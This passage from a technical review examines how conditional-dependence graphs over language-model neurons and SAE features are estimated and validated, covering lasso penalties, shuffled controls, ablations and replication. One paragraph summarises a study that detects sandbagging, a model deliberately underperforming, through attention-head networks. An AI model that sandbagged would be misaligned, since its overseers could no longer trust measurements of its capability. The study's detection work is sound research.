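5. Repeat this on 30 resamples. For each one, also shuffle every feature's values separately and fit a control graph.
6. Compare how often edges recur in the real and shuffled graphs, and keep those that meet a false discovery rate of 10%.

The post does not name the criterion for the sweep in step 3. The final number of edges depends heavily on the recurrence cut-off in step 6, as it does in stability selection.

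| Graphs that contain the edge | Edges, real data | Edges, shuffled data | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 30 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| at least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| at least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| at least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| at least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring an edge to appear in at least two graphs is enough to meet the 10% limit, and leaves 57,047 edges. Interpolating between the counts suggests that an average graph has about 13,500 edges and an average shuffled graph about 6,600. A single graph is therefore much less reliable, since chance could account for about half its edges. Two graphs share at most about a quarter of their edges.

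These estimates are rough because the shuffled control must overstate the number of chance edges. The shuffled data gave about 194,000 edges that appeared exactly once, but the real data gave only about 148,000. This is probably because related features in the real data fill candidate places that unrelated ones would otherwise take.

The 302 edges that appeared every time connect only 227 features. They form one component of 98 features, a few smaller ones, and many tiny ones that seem to be mostly near-duplicates. The smaller components look coherent. One has nine features for possessive pronouns, another has nine for forms of "to be", and a third has seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. The large component splits into less coherent communities, some of which mix technical jargon, legal language and code.

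A common cause left out of the graph could produce the same groups. Two pronoun features may share an edge only because both respond to the same word, such as "his".

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses a similar method. It screens candidates by their support (presumably the tokens on which they fire), runs the nodewise lasso, and calibrates the edges against resampled null data. The text came from FineWeb and from WMDP-bio, the biology part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The graphs were sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and they shared some of their structure across the two corpora. An edge found in both is less likely to come from the subject matter of one corpus, although it could still come from English phrases common to both.

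The paper also reports that neither raw correlations nor the similarity of the features' decoder vectors explains the graphs well. This is encouraging, because a graph that only repeated the strongest correlations would gain nothing from conditioning. But a lasso graph can also differ from the correlations for a bad reason, such as an arbitrary choice between two near-duplicate features.

### What the shuffled control tests

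Shuffling each feature separately preserves how often and how strongly it fires, but breaks its relation to every other feature. The control therefore guards well against coincidences between rare features, which Gaussian theory greatly underestimates. But its null hypothesis is that all the features are independent, so an edge that passes is evidence that two features are dependent, not that they remain dependent given the others.

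Suppose B is missing from the dictionary in the three-neuron chain. A and C then have a correlation of one third that no recorded feature accounts for. With 200 fresh independent samples and λ = 0.15 on standardised columns, the edge A–C appears in 99.8% of graphs, and the chance that it appears in all 30 graphs is about 95%. After shuffling, it appears in about 3%. This edge would get the best possible result from the control, even though A and C are independent given B.

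Shuffling single tokens also destroys the dependence between tokens of the same document. Suppose the 200 samples were ten tokens from each of 20 documents, and the products of two unrelated features had a within-document correlation of 0.2. The effective sample size would then be 71. By Gaussian theory, about 1.1% of such pairs would have a correlation above 0.3 in the real data, compared with 0.002% after shuffling. Over 30 fresh resamples, about 4% of the pairs would exceed 0.3 at least twice, compared with about two in ten million after shuffling. A cut-off of two appearances is therefore risky. These pairs would be very unlikely to appear ten times, so the 5,286 edges at that cut-off are much less likely to be chance correlations of this kind.

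If the resamples overlap, a chance correlation also tends to recur across the graphs fitted to the real data, but not across those fitted to shuffled data, because the data are shuffled anew for each graph. The estimated false discovery rate would then be too low.

Researchers could preserve the dependence within documents by shuffling the order of whole documents, separately for each feature, but this still tests only for dependence. To test the edge A–C for conditional dependence, they could predict A from its other neighbours, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and refit the graph. The new A keeps its linear relation to the other neighbours but has no separate link to C. If the edge appears as often as it did before the shuffle, it is poor evidence of a direct dependence. For on/off features, adding errors would give impossible values, so it would be better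 to draw A at random from its predicted probability of firing. Neither version corrects for a cause that is missing from the data.

### What StARS and EBIC would do with these counts

The graphs would count as extremely stable under StARS, even though 72% of their 204,609 edges appeared only once. Liu and colleagues average the disagreement over all possible edges, of which there are about 8.6 billion here. Even if all 204,609 edges had appeared in exactly half the graphs, the average would be about 0.000012, roughly 1/4,200 of the default limit of 0.05.

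StARS could not reach its instability limit at any λ on such data, so it would always choose the smallest λ on the grid. With 200 rows, the AND rule allows each feature at most 199 neighbours, so the graph can contain at most 0.15% of all pairs and the instability cannot exceed 0.003. The same happens whenever features outnumber the rows in each subsample by more than about 39 to 1, so the default limit also has no effect with 4,096 neurons and subsamples of 100.

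Stability selection is more informative. If the 30 resamples were half-samples of one table, its bound would allow fewer than 0.1 false edges among the 1,389 edges that appear in at least 20 of them. But the bound assumes that every unconnected pair is equally likely to get a false edge, and the shuffled graphs contradict this. If all pairs were equally likely to get chance edges, about two edges would appear in more than one of the 30 shuffled graphs, but 1,981 did, about 900 times as many. Multiplying the bound by 900 as a rough correction gives nearly 60 false edges, which would still leave most of the 1,389 credible as dependences.

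A few features probably get most of the chance edges because the others rarely fire. If the 200 samples are random tokens, a feature that fires at the average rate of one token in a thousand has an 82% chance of never firing in a given resample, and a feature that never fires there can't have an edge.

Rare features can produce false edges under EBIC too. With 200 samples and 131,072 features, a lone edge needs a partial correlation of about 0.37 at γ = 0.5 and 0.48 at γ = 1. Under Gaussian theory, roughly 700 unrelated pairs would pass at γ = 0.5 and almost none at γ = 1. But if two features each fire on two of the 200 tokens and coincide on one, their on/off correlation is 0.49. About 2% of unrelated pairs with these firing rates would coincide on one token by chance, and they would pass at either value of γ. Anyone using EBIC on such a table should also run it on shuffled data and count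 the edges it returns.

### CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, connects features in different layers. It uses a lasso to regress each feature in a layer on all the features in the layer before. The direction of each edge comes from the network's order of computation, because the data alone could not determine it.

Leaving later layers out of the regression also changes what an edge means. Suppose A and B are independent features, and C, one layer later, equals A + B plus noise, where A, B and the noise each have variance 1. A and B then have a partial correlation of −0.5 given C, so a conditional-dependence graph over all three contains an edge between A and B, although neither affects the other. CircuitLasso would give only the edges from A and B to C.

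The main example uses GPT-2 small, with 32,768 SAE features at each of 12 layers. The data are 8,551 sentences from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, in which linguists marked each sentence as grammatical or not. Yin and colleagues averaged each feature over the tokens in a sentence, so each sentence gives one row. Each regression has almost four times as many predictors as rows, and each pair of consecutive layers has about 1.07 billion possible edges.

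Their one reported comparison of penalties concerns a different regression, from the final layer's features to the grammaticality label. They chose λ = 10⁻⁵ because it had the highest test accuracy:

| Penalty | Sum of absolute coefficients | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | not given | 99.4% | 71.1% | 0.998 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9,258 | 95.7% | 72.8% | 0.668 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,899 | 85.4% | 72.5% | 0.557 |
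| stronger | 45 | 72.1% | 70.3% | 0.557 |
| strongest | 0.5 | 70.4% | 69.1% | 0.628 |

These results give little basis for choosing λ. The corpus has only 2,106 sentences outside the training set, so the difference in test accuracy between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ is about six sentences at most. The test loss, which also reflects the model's confidence, is lower with the larger penalty, and the sum of the coefficients is five times smaller. The strongest penalty leaves almost nothing in the model, yet its test accuracy is only 3.7 percentage points below the best.

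The chosen model isn't very sparse either. About 14% of its coefficients, or some 4,600, exceed 0.41 in absolute value. The top five range from 10.5 to 12.3 and together make up only 0.6% of the total, although Yin and colleagues say they clearly dominate. This fits Meinshausen and Bühlmann's proof that the λ with the lowest prediction error can admit false neighbours.

Nodewise EBIC would be easy to apply to the regressions between layers. With 8,551 rows and 32,768 candidates, a single predictor would need a partial correlation of about 0.05 to be selected at γ = 0.5. If all the features were unrelated and Gaussian, about 11,000 pairs between two consecutive layers would pass that threshold by chance, compared with about 50 at γ = 1. The higher setting is clearly better at this size, although averages of sparse features may produce more false edges than Gaussian theory predicts.

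Some of the fitted paths make sense, such as the edges linking features for words ending in "-self" in layers 8 to 12. Other edges are less plausible, such as one from a hunger or thirst feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues attribute this edge to words that often occur in the same sentence. Averaging over tokens makes such an edge possible, since the two features need not fire on the same word. In one of their sentences, "He said that himself was hungry", the correlation can't come from the hunger feature affecting the "-self" feature, because "hungry" comes after "himself" and GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

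### CircuitLasso on networks with known circuits

Yin and colleagues also tested the method on InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to implement known circuits. The nodes are attention and MLP components instead of SAE features. The comparison includes edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a connection carried its value from an altered prompt, and a more accurate variant, EAP-ig. The table averages results over the 16 main cases, which have two to eight true edges each. The row for an empty graph follows from those numbers.

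| Method | False edges | Missed edges | Total errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | – | 0 |
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 2.3 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| EAP-ig | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.2 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

CircuitLasso performs close to the best intervention-based method, but it averages only one fewer error per case than an empty graph. It made fewer errors than the empty graph in 11 of the 16 cases. In nine cases the true circuit has just two edges, and CircuitLasso found one of them in seven of these cases and neither in the other two.

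The average precision understates how accurate CircuitLasso's reported edges are. In three cases it seems to have returned no edges, which Yin and colleagues count as zero precision. Pooling the edges from all 16 cases gives a precision of about 76% for CircuitLasso and 75% for EAP-ig. All seven of CircuitLasso's false edges come from two cases, so the edges it reports are usually right and its main problem is missing edges.

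A version with nonlinear regressions averaged 2.1 errors, slightly fewer than EAP-ig, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version. In two of the three cases where the linear version apparently returned no edges, the nonlinear version made one error instead of two, so it found at least one of the two true edges. This suggests that some of the misses come from the linear approximation rather than a shortage of data.

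A seventeenth case, a network that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", was harder. Judging from the overall averages, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on it. Results on the small cases are therefore weak evidence of accuracy among thousands of features, where there are far more possible false edges.

### Regressions between class scores

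Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories*, used lasso regressions to predict each of an image classifier's category scores from the others. The nodes are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. In their examples, three or four other categories were enough to predict the target score, with average errors of about 1% to 4% within a network. Replacing the real score with the prediction hardly changed accuracy over the whole validation set. They treat the lasso penalty λ as a free setting and require only that a suitable value exists.

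They trace these relations to a nearly singular covariance matrix, in which one category's score adds little information to the rest. In ResNet-18, one of the networks they tested, this is partly because the last layer computes 1,000 scores from 512 numbers, so there must be exact linear relations among the scores whatever the images show. As with the GPT-2 pre-activations, a small prediction error is therefore not evidence that the selected categories are specially connected.

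The same regressions also worked between two networks that Feng and colleagues trained independently. For almost every image, ResNet-50's score for "hamster" was close to 3.395 times the sum of another network's scores for "broccoli", "guinea pig" and "corn". The two networks have different architectures and share no connections, but they were processing the same images. A strong and accurate regression edge can therefore join two units that cannot influence each other.

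### Graphs with a fixed share of edges

Most graphs over artificial neurons don't condition on anything. *Functional Network* (2022) weights each pair of hidden neurons by the absolute value of their Pearson correlation. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) lists partial correlation as an option but uses Pearson correlation, because brain researchers commonly do and because it takes little computation, even for large networks.

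*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* builds a separate correlation graph for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Its method, graph probing, trains a simple model to predict a property of the text from the graph. With about 10,000 texts for each language model, the graphs explained 91% of the variance in how well GPT-2 predicted the text, compared with about 40% for the activations. Removing 90% of the edges hardly reduced this figure, and graphs with only the strongest 1% of edges still explained more than 60%.

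These results support the graph as a whole but not its individual edges. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of connections, because the full graph of a 768-neuron layer contains nearly 300,000 different correlations, while an average activation vector contains 768 numbers. Keeping the strongest 1% of correlations always produces edges. Even if all 768 neurons were unrelated, 256 independent tokens would give about 2,900 edges, with correlations above roughly 0.16.

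Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) also use conventions from brain research to set the number of edges in their networks of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. Their paper, *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. They recorded every head's output at the last token of each of 400 multiple-choice questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly.

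Each output is a vector, so they compared heads through canonical correlations, the strongest correlations between weighted sums of one head's outputs and weighted sums of another's. They combined these into one score per pair:

−½ Σ log(1 − ρ²)

The researchers then kept the highest-scoring 25% of pairs, the midpoint of the 15% to 35% range that most brain-network studies use. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 attention heads, so the average head gets about 1,280 neighbours. Many of these links must be indirect. The scores also include chance correlation, because each one is calculated from the best-matching combinations. If the researchers kept 20 directions per head, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated heads would be about 0.44 with 400 questions.

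A fixed density suits comparing the two conditions better than it would suit a search for direct dependences. Both conditions have the same number of edges, so the comparison is of where the edges fall, and it would miss a drop in similarity that affected every pair equally. Sandbagging reduced the connections within groups of heads in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods, by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of all possible connections per head. Rewording the honest prompt changed them by at most 0.24 points. The ranking of heads by how much they changed also stayed similar at densities from 15% to 35%. This is good evidence that the two conditions differ, but it does not show that any particular pair of heads interacts.

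Conditional tests are much easier with fewer nodes. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) reduces a model's activity to 12 units and records them over the successive steps of a task. It applies J-PCMCI+, which tests whether one unit's past activity still predicts another's after adjusting for other units. Twelve units have only 144 possible links from one step to the next, including links from a unit to itself, so the analysis can use nonlinear tests that would be impractical for thousands of neurons. The data also include runs in which the researchers directly changed a unit's activity, which helps distinguish one unit's influence on another from the effect of a shared cause. The graph still depends on the choice of the 12 units, and a cause outside them can create a false link, just as a missing column can in a Gaussian graph.

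## Whether an edge reflects the network's computation

Suppose a graph over one MLP layer contains no mistakes, so that every edge joins two neurons that really do depend on each other given the rest. It still wouldn't be a wiring diagram, because neurons in the same layer don't act on each other. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the activation of neuron j as

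σ(w_j · x + b_j)

Here x is the layer's normalised input at one token, w_j holds the neuron's input weights, b_j is a constant and σ is the activation function GELU. No other neuron of the layer appears in the formula. The layer's output goes only to later layers. Attention there can carry it to later tokens, but never back to an earlier layer. On a fixed text, the effect of one neuron on another in the same layer is therefore exactly zero at every token. (When the model writes its own text, a neuron can influence the next token and so the whole layer at the next step.)

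The covariance between two neurons before GELU is w_iᵀΣw_j, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The network's weights stay the same from one text to another, but Σ depends on the text as well as on the earlier layers. Suppose one neuron responds only to a direction for "defendant" and another only to an unrelated direction for "appeal". If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 in court judgments and zero in recipes, the neurons will have the same correlations before GELU.

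The features of an SAE trained on a single layer also share one input vector. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations at each token, so a strongly active feature can push a weaker one to zero. An edge may therefore result from this selection, which happens in the SAE and not in the language model.

### Common targets and common sources

Adding later layers brings real connections into the graph, but it also joins neurons that feed the same target, such as A and B in the CircuitLasso example, where C equals A + B plus noise. Reducing the variance of that noise from 1 to 0.25 strengthens the partial correlation of A and B from −0.5 to −0.80:

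| Pair | Correlation | Precision entry | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 0.67 | −4 | 0.89 |
| B–C | 0.67 | −4 | 0.89 |
| A–B | 0 | 4 | −0.80 |

A carries information about B only when C is also known. For example, if C is 2, the best guess for B is 0.4 when A is 1.5, and 1.2 when A is 0.5.

*Learning Large Causal Structures from Inverse Covariance Matrix via Sparse Matrix Decomposition* (2022) gives the general formula for linear systems. Each target that two variables share adds a term to their precision entry, equal to the product of their weights into the target divided by the target's noise variance. Here the term is 1 × 1 / 0.25 = 4. Loh (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, uses the non-zero entries to recover the "moralized" graph, which joins any two variables that share a target. The method doesn't require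 Gaussian data.

In a trained network, the noise in C consists mostly of inputs that the table leaves out, so recording more of them makes these edges stronger. Suppose C is the sum of 100 independent inputs, including A and B, each with variance 1, plus noise with variance 1. If the table holds only A, B and C, the partial correlation of A and B is −0.01. If it holds all 100 inputs and C, every pair of inputs has a partial correlation of −0.5. The correct graph then has 100 edges that match connections and 4,950 edges between inputs that aren't connected to each other.

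A heavy penalty can hide common-target edges. In the three-neuron example, with standardised columns, the graphical lasso omits the A–B edge for λ between 0.21 and 0.67. Lowering λ below 0.21 to find weaker connections adds the edge.

Real connections can also be missing from the graph. A direct connection from A to B contributes minus its weight, divided by B's noise variance, to the same precision entry. If that weight is 1 and both B and C have noise variance 1, the two contributions cancel, and the correct graph has no edge between A and B even though A directly affects B.

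Leaving layers out causes the opposite problem, because two neurons that receive input from the same earlier neuron stay connected if that neuron is missing from the data, as A and C did in the original chain without B. A graph over one layer leaves out all such sources. Recording more layers therefore removes some edges between neurons that share a source, but creates edges between neurons that share a target.

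### Ordering the neurons by layer

CircuitLasso avoids common-target edges by regressing each feature only on the previous layer. This can still produce false edges, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total from which all later layers read. Suppose a neuron S in layer 8 feeds P in layer 9 and Q in layer 10, and P and Q each equal S plus independent noise, where S and both noise terms have variance 1. Regressing Q on layer 9 alone gives P a coefficient of 0.5, and adding S to the regression reduces it to zero. Including every earlier layer fixes this case, but attention also brings in information from other tokens, which the regression omits if each row of data covers only one token. A linear regression also misses nonlinear effects of the earlier neurons, and other neurons can get nonzero coefficients because they help predict those effects.

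The weights are better evidence of direct connections than the activations are. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) split a neuron's input into exact contributions from every earlier neuron, attention output and embedding. An earlier neuron contributes its activation times the dot product of its output weights with the target's input weights, divided by a normalising factor. They rank connections by the variance of this contribution.

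They then kept only the top 5% of neurons and attention outputs for each target and replaced the rest with their averages. In most layers of four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the result still separated a neuron's active tokens from its inactive ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Keeping a random 25% gave only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. Ranking by activity alone did much worse than the full score, so most of the information about a particular target is in the weights.

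A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 possible inputs of this kind, so 5% is still about 2,150 neighbours. Knittel and Pfister treat such figures as upper bounds. If a neuron did have 2,150 inputs, the lasso would need about 48,000 independent samples to identify them under Wainwright's threshold, even if the inputs were uncorrelated. A graph with ten neighbours per neuron, fitted to 1,000 prompts, would miss nearly all of those inputs. The weight-based score needs much less data because it estimates one variance per component instead of one association per pair.

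### Three claims and their tests

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| A and B are associated, given the other neurons, in this corpus | Estimate the edge again on held-out documents |
| The association also holds in other text | Estimate it on a second corpus |
| A influences B inside the model | Ablate or patch A and measure B |

In the first test, the researcher selects edges using half the documents, then estimates them without a penalty on the other half, adjusting for the same neighbours. Suppose 810 of 1,000 edges pass a one-sided 5% test for their original sign. If true edges almost always pass, about 200 of the 1,000 were false, because 800 true edges and 5% of the 200 false ones add up to 810. The standard errors must be calculated from variation between documents.

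Estimating the graph again on a second corpus changes Σ but not the network's weights, so keeping only the edges that appear in both graphs can remove those that depend on one subject or style. Sparse graphs share few edges by chance. Two unrelated graphs with 20,000 edges each on 4,096 neurons would share about 48. It is better to compare the estimated edge strengths too, since an edge may be missing from the second graph only because it fell just below the threshold.

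Even edges found using the network's gradients change with the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used the intervention-based method EAP-ig to find separate circuits for different versions of the same task, such as prompts with different syntax. Across 136 pairs of versions, a circuit from one version often failed on the other. When each circuit failed on the other's version, the two shared a median of 45% of the edges found in either circuit, compared with 54% when each worked on the other's version. A moderate overlap between two graphs is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the same mechanism on both corpora.

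The third test requires intervening on neuron A. Ablation sets A's activation to zero or to its average, and patching replaces it with its value from another prompt. Neurons in the same layer don't affect each other, so those pairs need no experiment. For neurons in different layers, the researcher has to separate direct effects from indirect ones. If A affects C only through B, ablating A changes C even though the correct graph has no edge between A and C. To test for that edge, the researcher intervenes on A while holding the recorded neurons between A and C at their original values.

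Ablation can disturb the whole network, so a measured change also needs a control. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the change in the target feature by the average change in all the others, and treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of general damage. For an edge, the same ratio can compare the change in B with the average change in the other neurons in B's layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) guards against general damage by interpreting an effect only while the model still gives valid true-or-false answers.

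The most useful comparison for a conditional graph is between pairs of neurons joined by an edge and pairs without an edge that have similar firing rates, layers and plain correlations. If ablating neuron A affects its matched non-neighbours as much as its neighbours, conditioning has added no information about which neurons A influences.

### How well observational links predict interventions

No published study appears to have tested the edges of a large conditional-dependence graph in this way. CircuitLasso's results on small networks with known circuits come closest. Other recent work tests neurons or groups of neurons, often starting from correlations or joint activity.

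Shilov and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, building neuron communities from eight scores on a million prompts. For each score, they picked the top five neurons per layer on every prompt and grouped neurons that often ranked together into communities. They counted a community as explaining a prompt if, in at least one layer, removing it changed the prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons changed the prediction little. As a baseline, they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer.

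| Score used to pick neurons | Held-out prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Groups built from activations alone did no better than shuffled ones. The shuffled groups are a hard baseline to beat because they reuse neurons from communities that had already passed the tests. The communities were also built from joint activity without conditioning, so a conditional graph might do better. But the result is a strong reason not to treat neurons that are active together as parts of a mechanism. Adding the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each neuron, more than tripled the coverage.

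*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* reports a much larger effect for correlation graphs. In a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, setting the 1% of neurons with the most or strongest correlations to zero cut accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU by 45% to 70%, while removing random neurons cut it by less than 1%. This shows that highly correlated neurons matter, but not that neurons joined by an edge influence each other. The neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, and the few with extreme values could be both highly correlated and damaging to remove. Removing the most active neurons did less harm, which partly addresses this concern.

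*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a graph with ordered layers. It connects SAE features in adjacent layers when their activations correlate across the tokens of a prompt, then intervenes on whole connected components. Because each intervention acts on a whole component, even a clear effect doesn't show which edges inside it are correct.

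Ablating single neurons can also miss real influence, because other neurons can often take over. Shilov and colleagues removed neurons from the six-neuron community for words after "an" and measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.06 to 0.07 after removing any one neuron, 0.65 after removing a particular two, and 2.20 after removing a particular three. But in a community that copies names from the context, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

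*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found similar redundancy in a language model with a modified MLP layer. Ablating single units changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats of KL divergence. Removing the direction that distinguishes function words from content words, and so every unit's contribution to it, had 148 times the effect of removing a random direction of equal size. A lack of effect from ablating A alone is therefore poor evidence that an edge is spurious, and the researcher should also ablate A together with its near-duplicates.

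Partial effects are also common. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten SAE features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in sentences about giving something to someone. Ablating a feature lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 logits on average when the feature responded to that name, and had almost no effect otherwise. The features weren't necessary even as a group, so the model had other ways to get the answer.

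Gradients can find influential neurons with few prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used 300 pairs of sentences per task to select neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject. When they left about 200 MLP neurons intact and set the rest to their averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb on 40 held-out pairs. Three hundred samples would be far too few for a reliable graph over the model's neurons. The gradient method can work with so few because it uses the network's own equations, whereas EBIC and StARS use only the activations. However, it needs a specific output to explain, unlike a conditional-dependence graph.

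### Repeating the training run

A graph that passes every test above still describes only one network. If we train the same architecture again from different random weights, neuron 17 in the new network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the first. More prompts can't reduce the uncertainty about other training runs, since they all run through the same network.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons with counterparts in five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the highest correlation with randomly mixed neurons and averaged the differences over the four models. The average exceeded 0.5 for 4.2% of neurons in GPT-2 small, 1.2% in GPT-2 medium, and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, which belongs to another model family.

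*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that in the small models, the share of these "universal" neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 training steps to 5.7% after 300,000. The share depends heavily on the threshold, with a cut-off of 0.4 giving 11.3% and 0.6 giving 2.4%. The lower share in GPT-2 medium may be partly an artefact because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the subtracted baseline could grow faster with model size than the correlation between real neurons.

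At these rates, few edges can be compared neuron by neuron. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with 5.7% universal, about 175 have a counterpart, and pairs among them make up 0.3% of all pairs. Any other edge has no corresponding pair to check, so it can't be counted as a failure to replicate.

The universal neurons may still be the ones worth studying. Nandan and colleagues found that ablating all of them changed predictions substantially, while ablating all the other neurons had minimal effect. If this description is literal, the second ablation removed about 94% of the model's MLP neurons, so the small effect is surprising and needs an independent check.

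Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar layout either. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared versions of Pythia-14M trained on identical batches from different seeds. Their ability to resolve ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but their most important attention heads were in different layers. Replicating a graph may therefore mean looking for the same groups and functions, wherever they are. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training, says nobody has done this for most published circuits.

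SAE features add another source of randomness, since two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features one to one by the similarity of their weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them, and two with 32,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

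Agreement between SAEs is much higher with a smaller dictionary on GPT-2. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE 75% of the time on average. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Much longer training still left about 8% unstable. With an older ReLU design, 81% of features were stable, but the SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

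An edge can reappear only if both of its features do. If features matched independently, both would reappear about 56% of the time in the GPT-2 setting and 9% in the Llama setting. Connected features may reappear together more often if they are more stable than average. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design favours concepts arranged in a particular way, so using different designs adds further variation.

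Dropping unstable features before fitting the graph is a sensible precaution. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them did little harm to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Keeping only the stable half would also leave about 27% of the possible edges. The unstable features still have some structure, however, because as a set they span similar directions in every SAE, though each SAE divides those directions differently. A researcher who wants to keep them could group them and compare edges between the groups.

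Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the features were stable, although automatic explanations of them could still score well. The same control would suit a dependence graph, because a network with random weights has learned nothing, so any edge in its graph comes from the text and the architecture.

### Simulating from the fitted graph

Researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are, as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes. For a dependence graph, anyone who has the fitted model can get a rough answer without collecting more data:

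1. Refit the selected edges without a penalty to get a precision matrix. If there are too few samples for that, use the penalised estimate, whose edges are weaker and therefore harder to recover.
2. Simulate n independent Gaussian rows with that precision matrix and the same p columns. If the original rows were dependent, use their effective sample size for n.
3. Run the whole procedure again, with the same standardisation, grid of penalties and selection rule.
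4. Count how many of the original edges return and how many new ones appear.
5. Repeat this at least 20 times, and do the same with simulated columns that are all independent.

With 4,096 neurons, 500 samples and EBIC at γ = 0.5, a lone edge needs a partial correlation of 0.21. Treating each edge as a separate test, the simulation would return these shares:

| Partial correlation in the fitted graph | Share of simulations in which the edge returns |
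|---|---|
| 0.22 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 82% |
| 0.30 | 98% |

If the procedure recovers only 60% of the edges, it couldn't reliably find the fitted graph even if that graph were the true one. Missing edges then mean very little, and another sample of the same size would probably give a noticeably different graph.

The new edges matter as much as the returning ones, because a rule that joins every pair returns all the original edges. The simulation with independent columns shows whether a rule adds false edges. By the earlier calculation, StARS with its default threshold would report 7,000 to 9,000 edges from 500 samples of 4,096 unrelated neurons, so a StARS graph of about that size from real activations would be no evidence of structure.

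A good simulation result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the rule selects edges whose strength the sample happens to exaggerate. An edge with a true partial correlation of 0.18 would pass the threshold in about 23% of new 500-sample datasets. When it does pass, its fitted strength averages about 0.24, so simulations based on the fitted values return it about 70% of the time. The simulations would also return each of the 15 or so edges that would appear by chance among 4,096 unrelated neurons about 58% of the time. Estimating the edge strengths on held-out documents before simulating would remove this bias.

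The simulation also assumes that the fitted model is correct. Its rows are independent and Gaussian, and its columns include every common cause. An edge that comes from the topic of the text, a shared input or a common target would reappear in the simulation as reliably as any other edge of the same strength.
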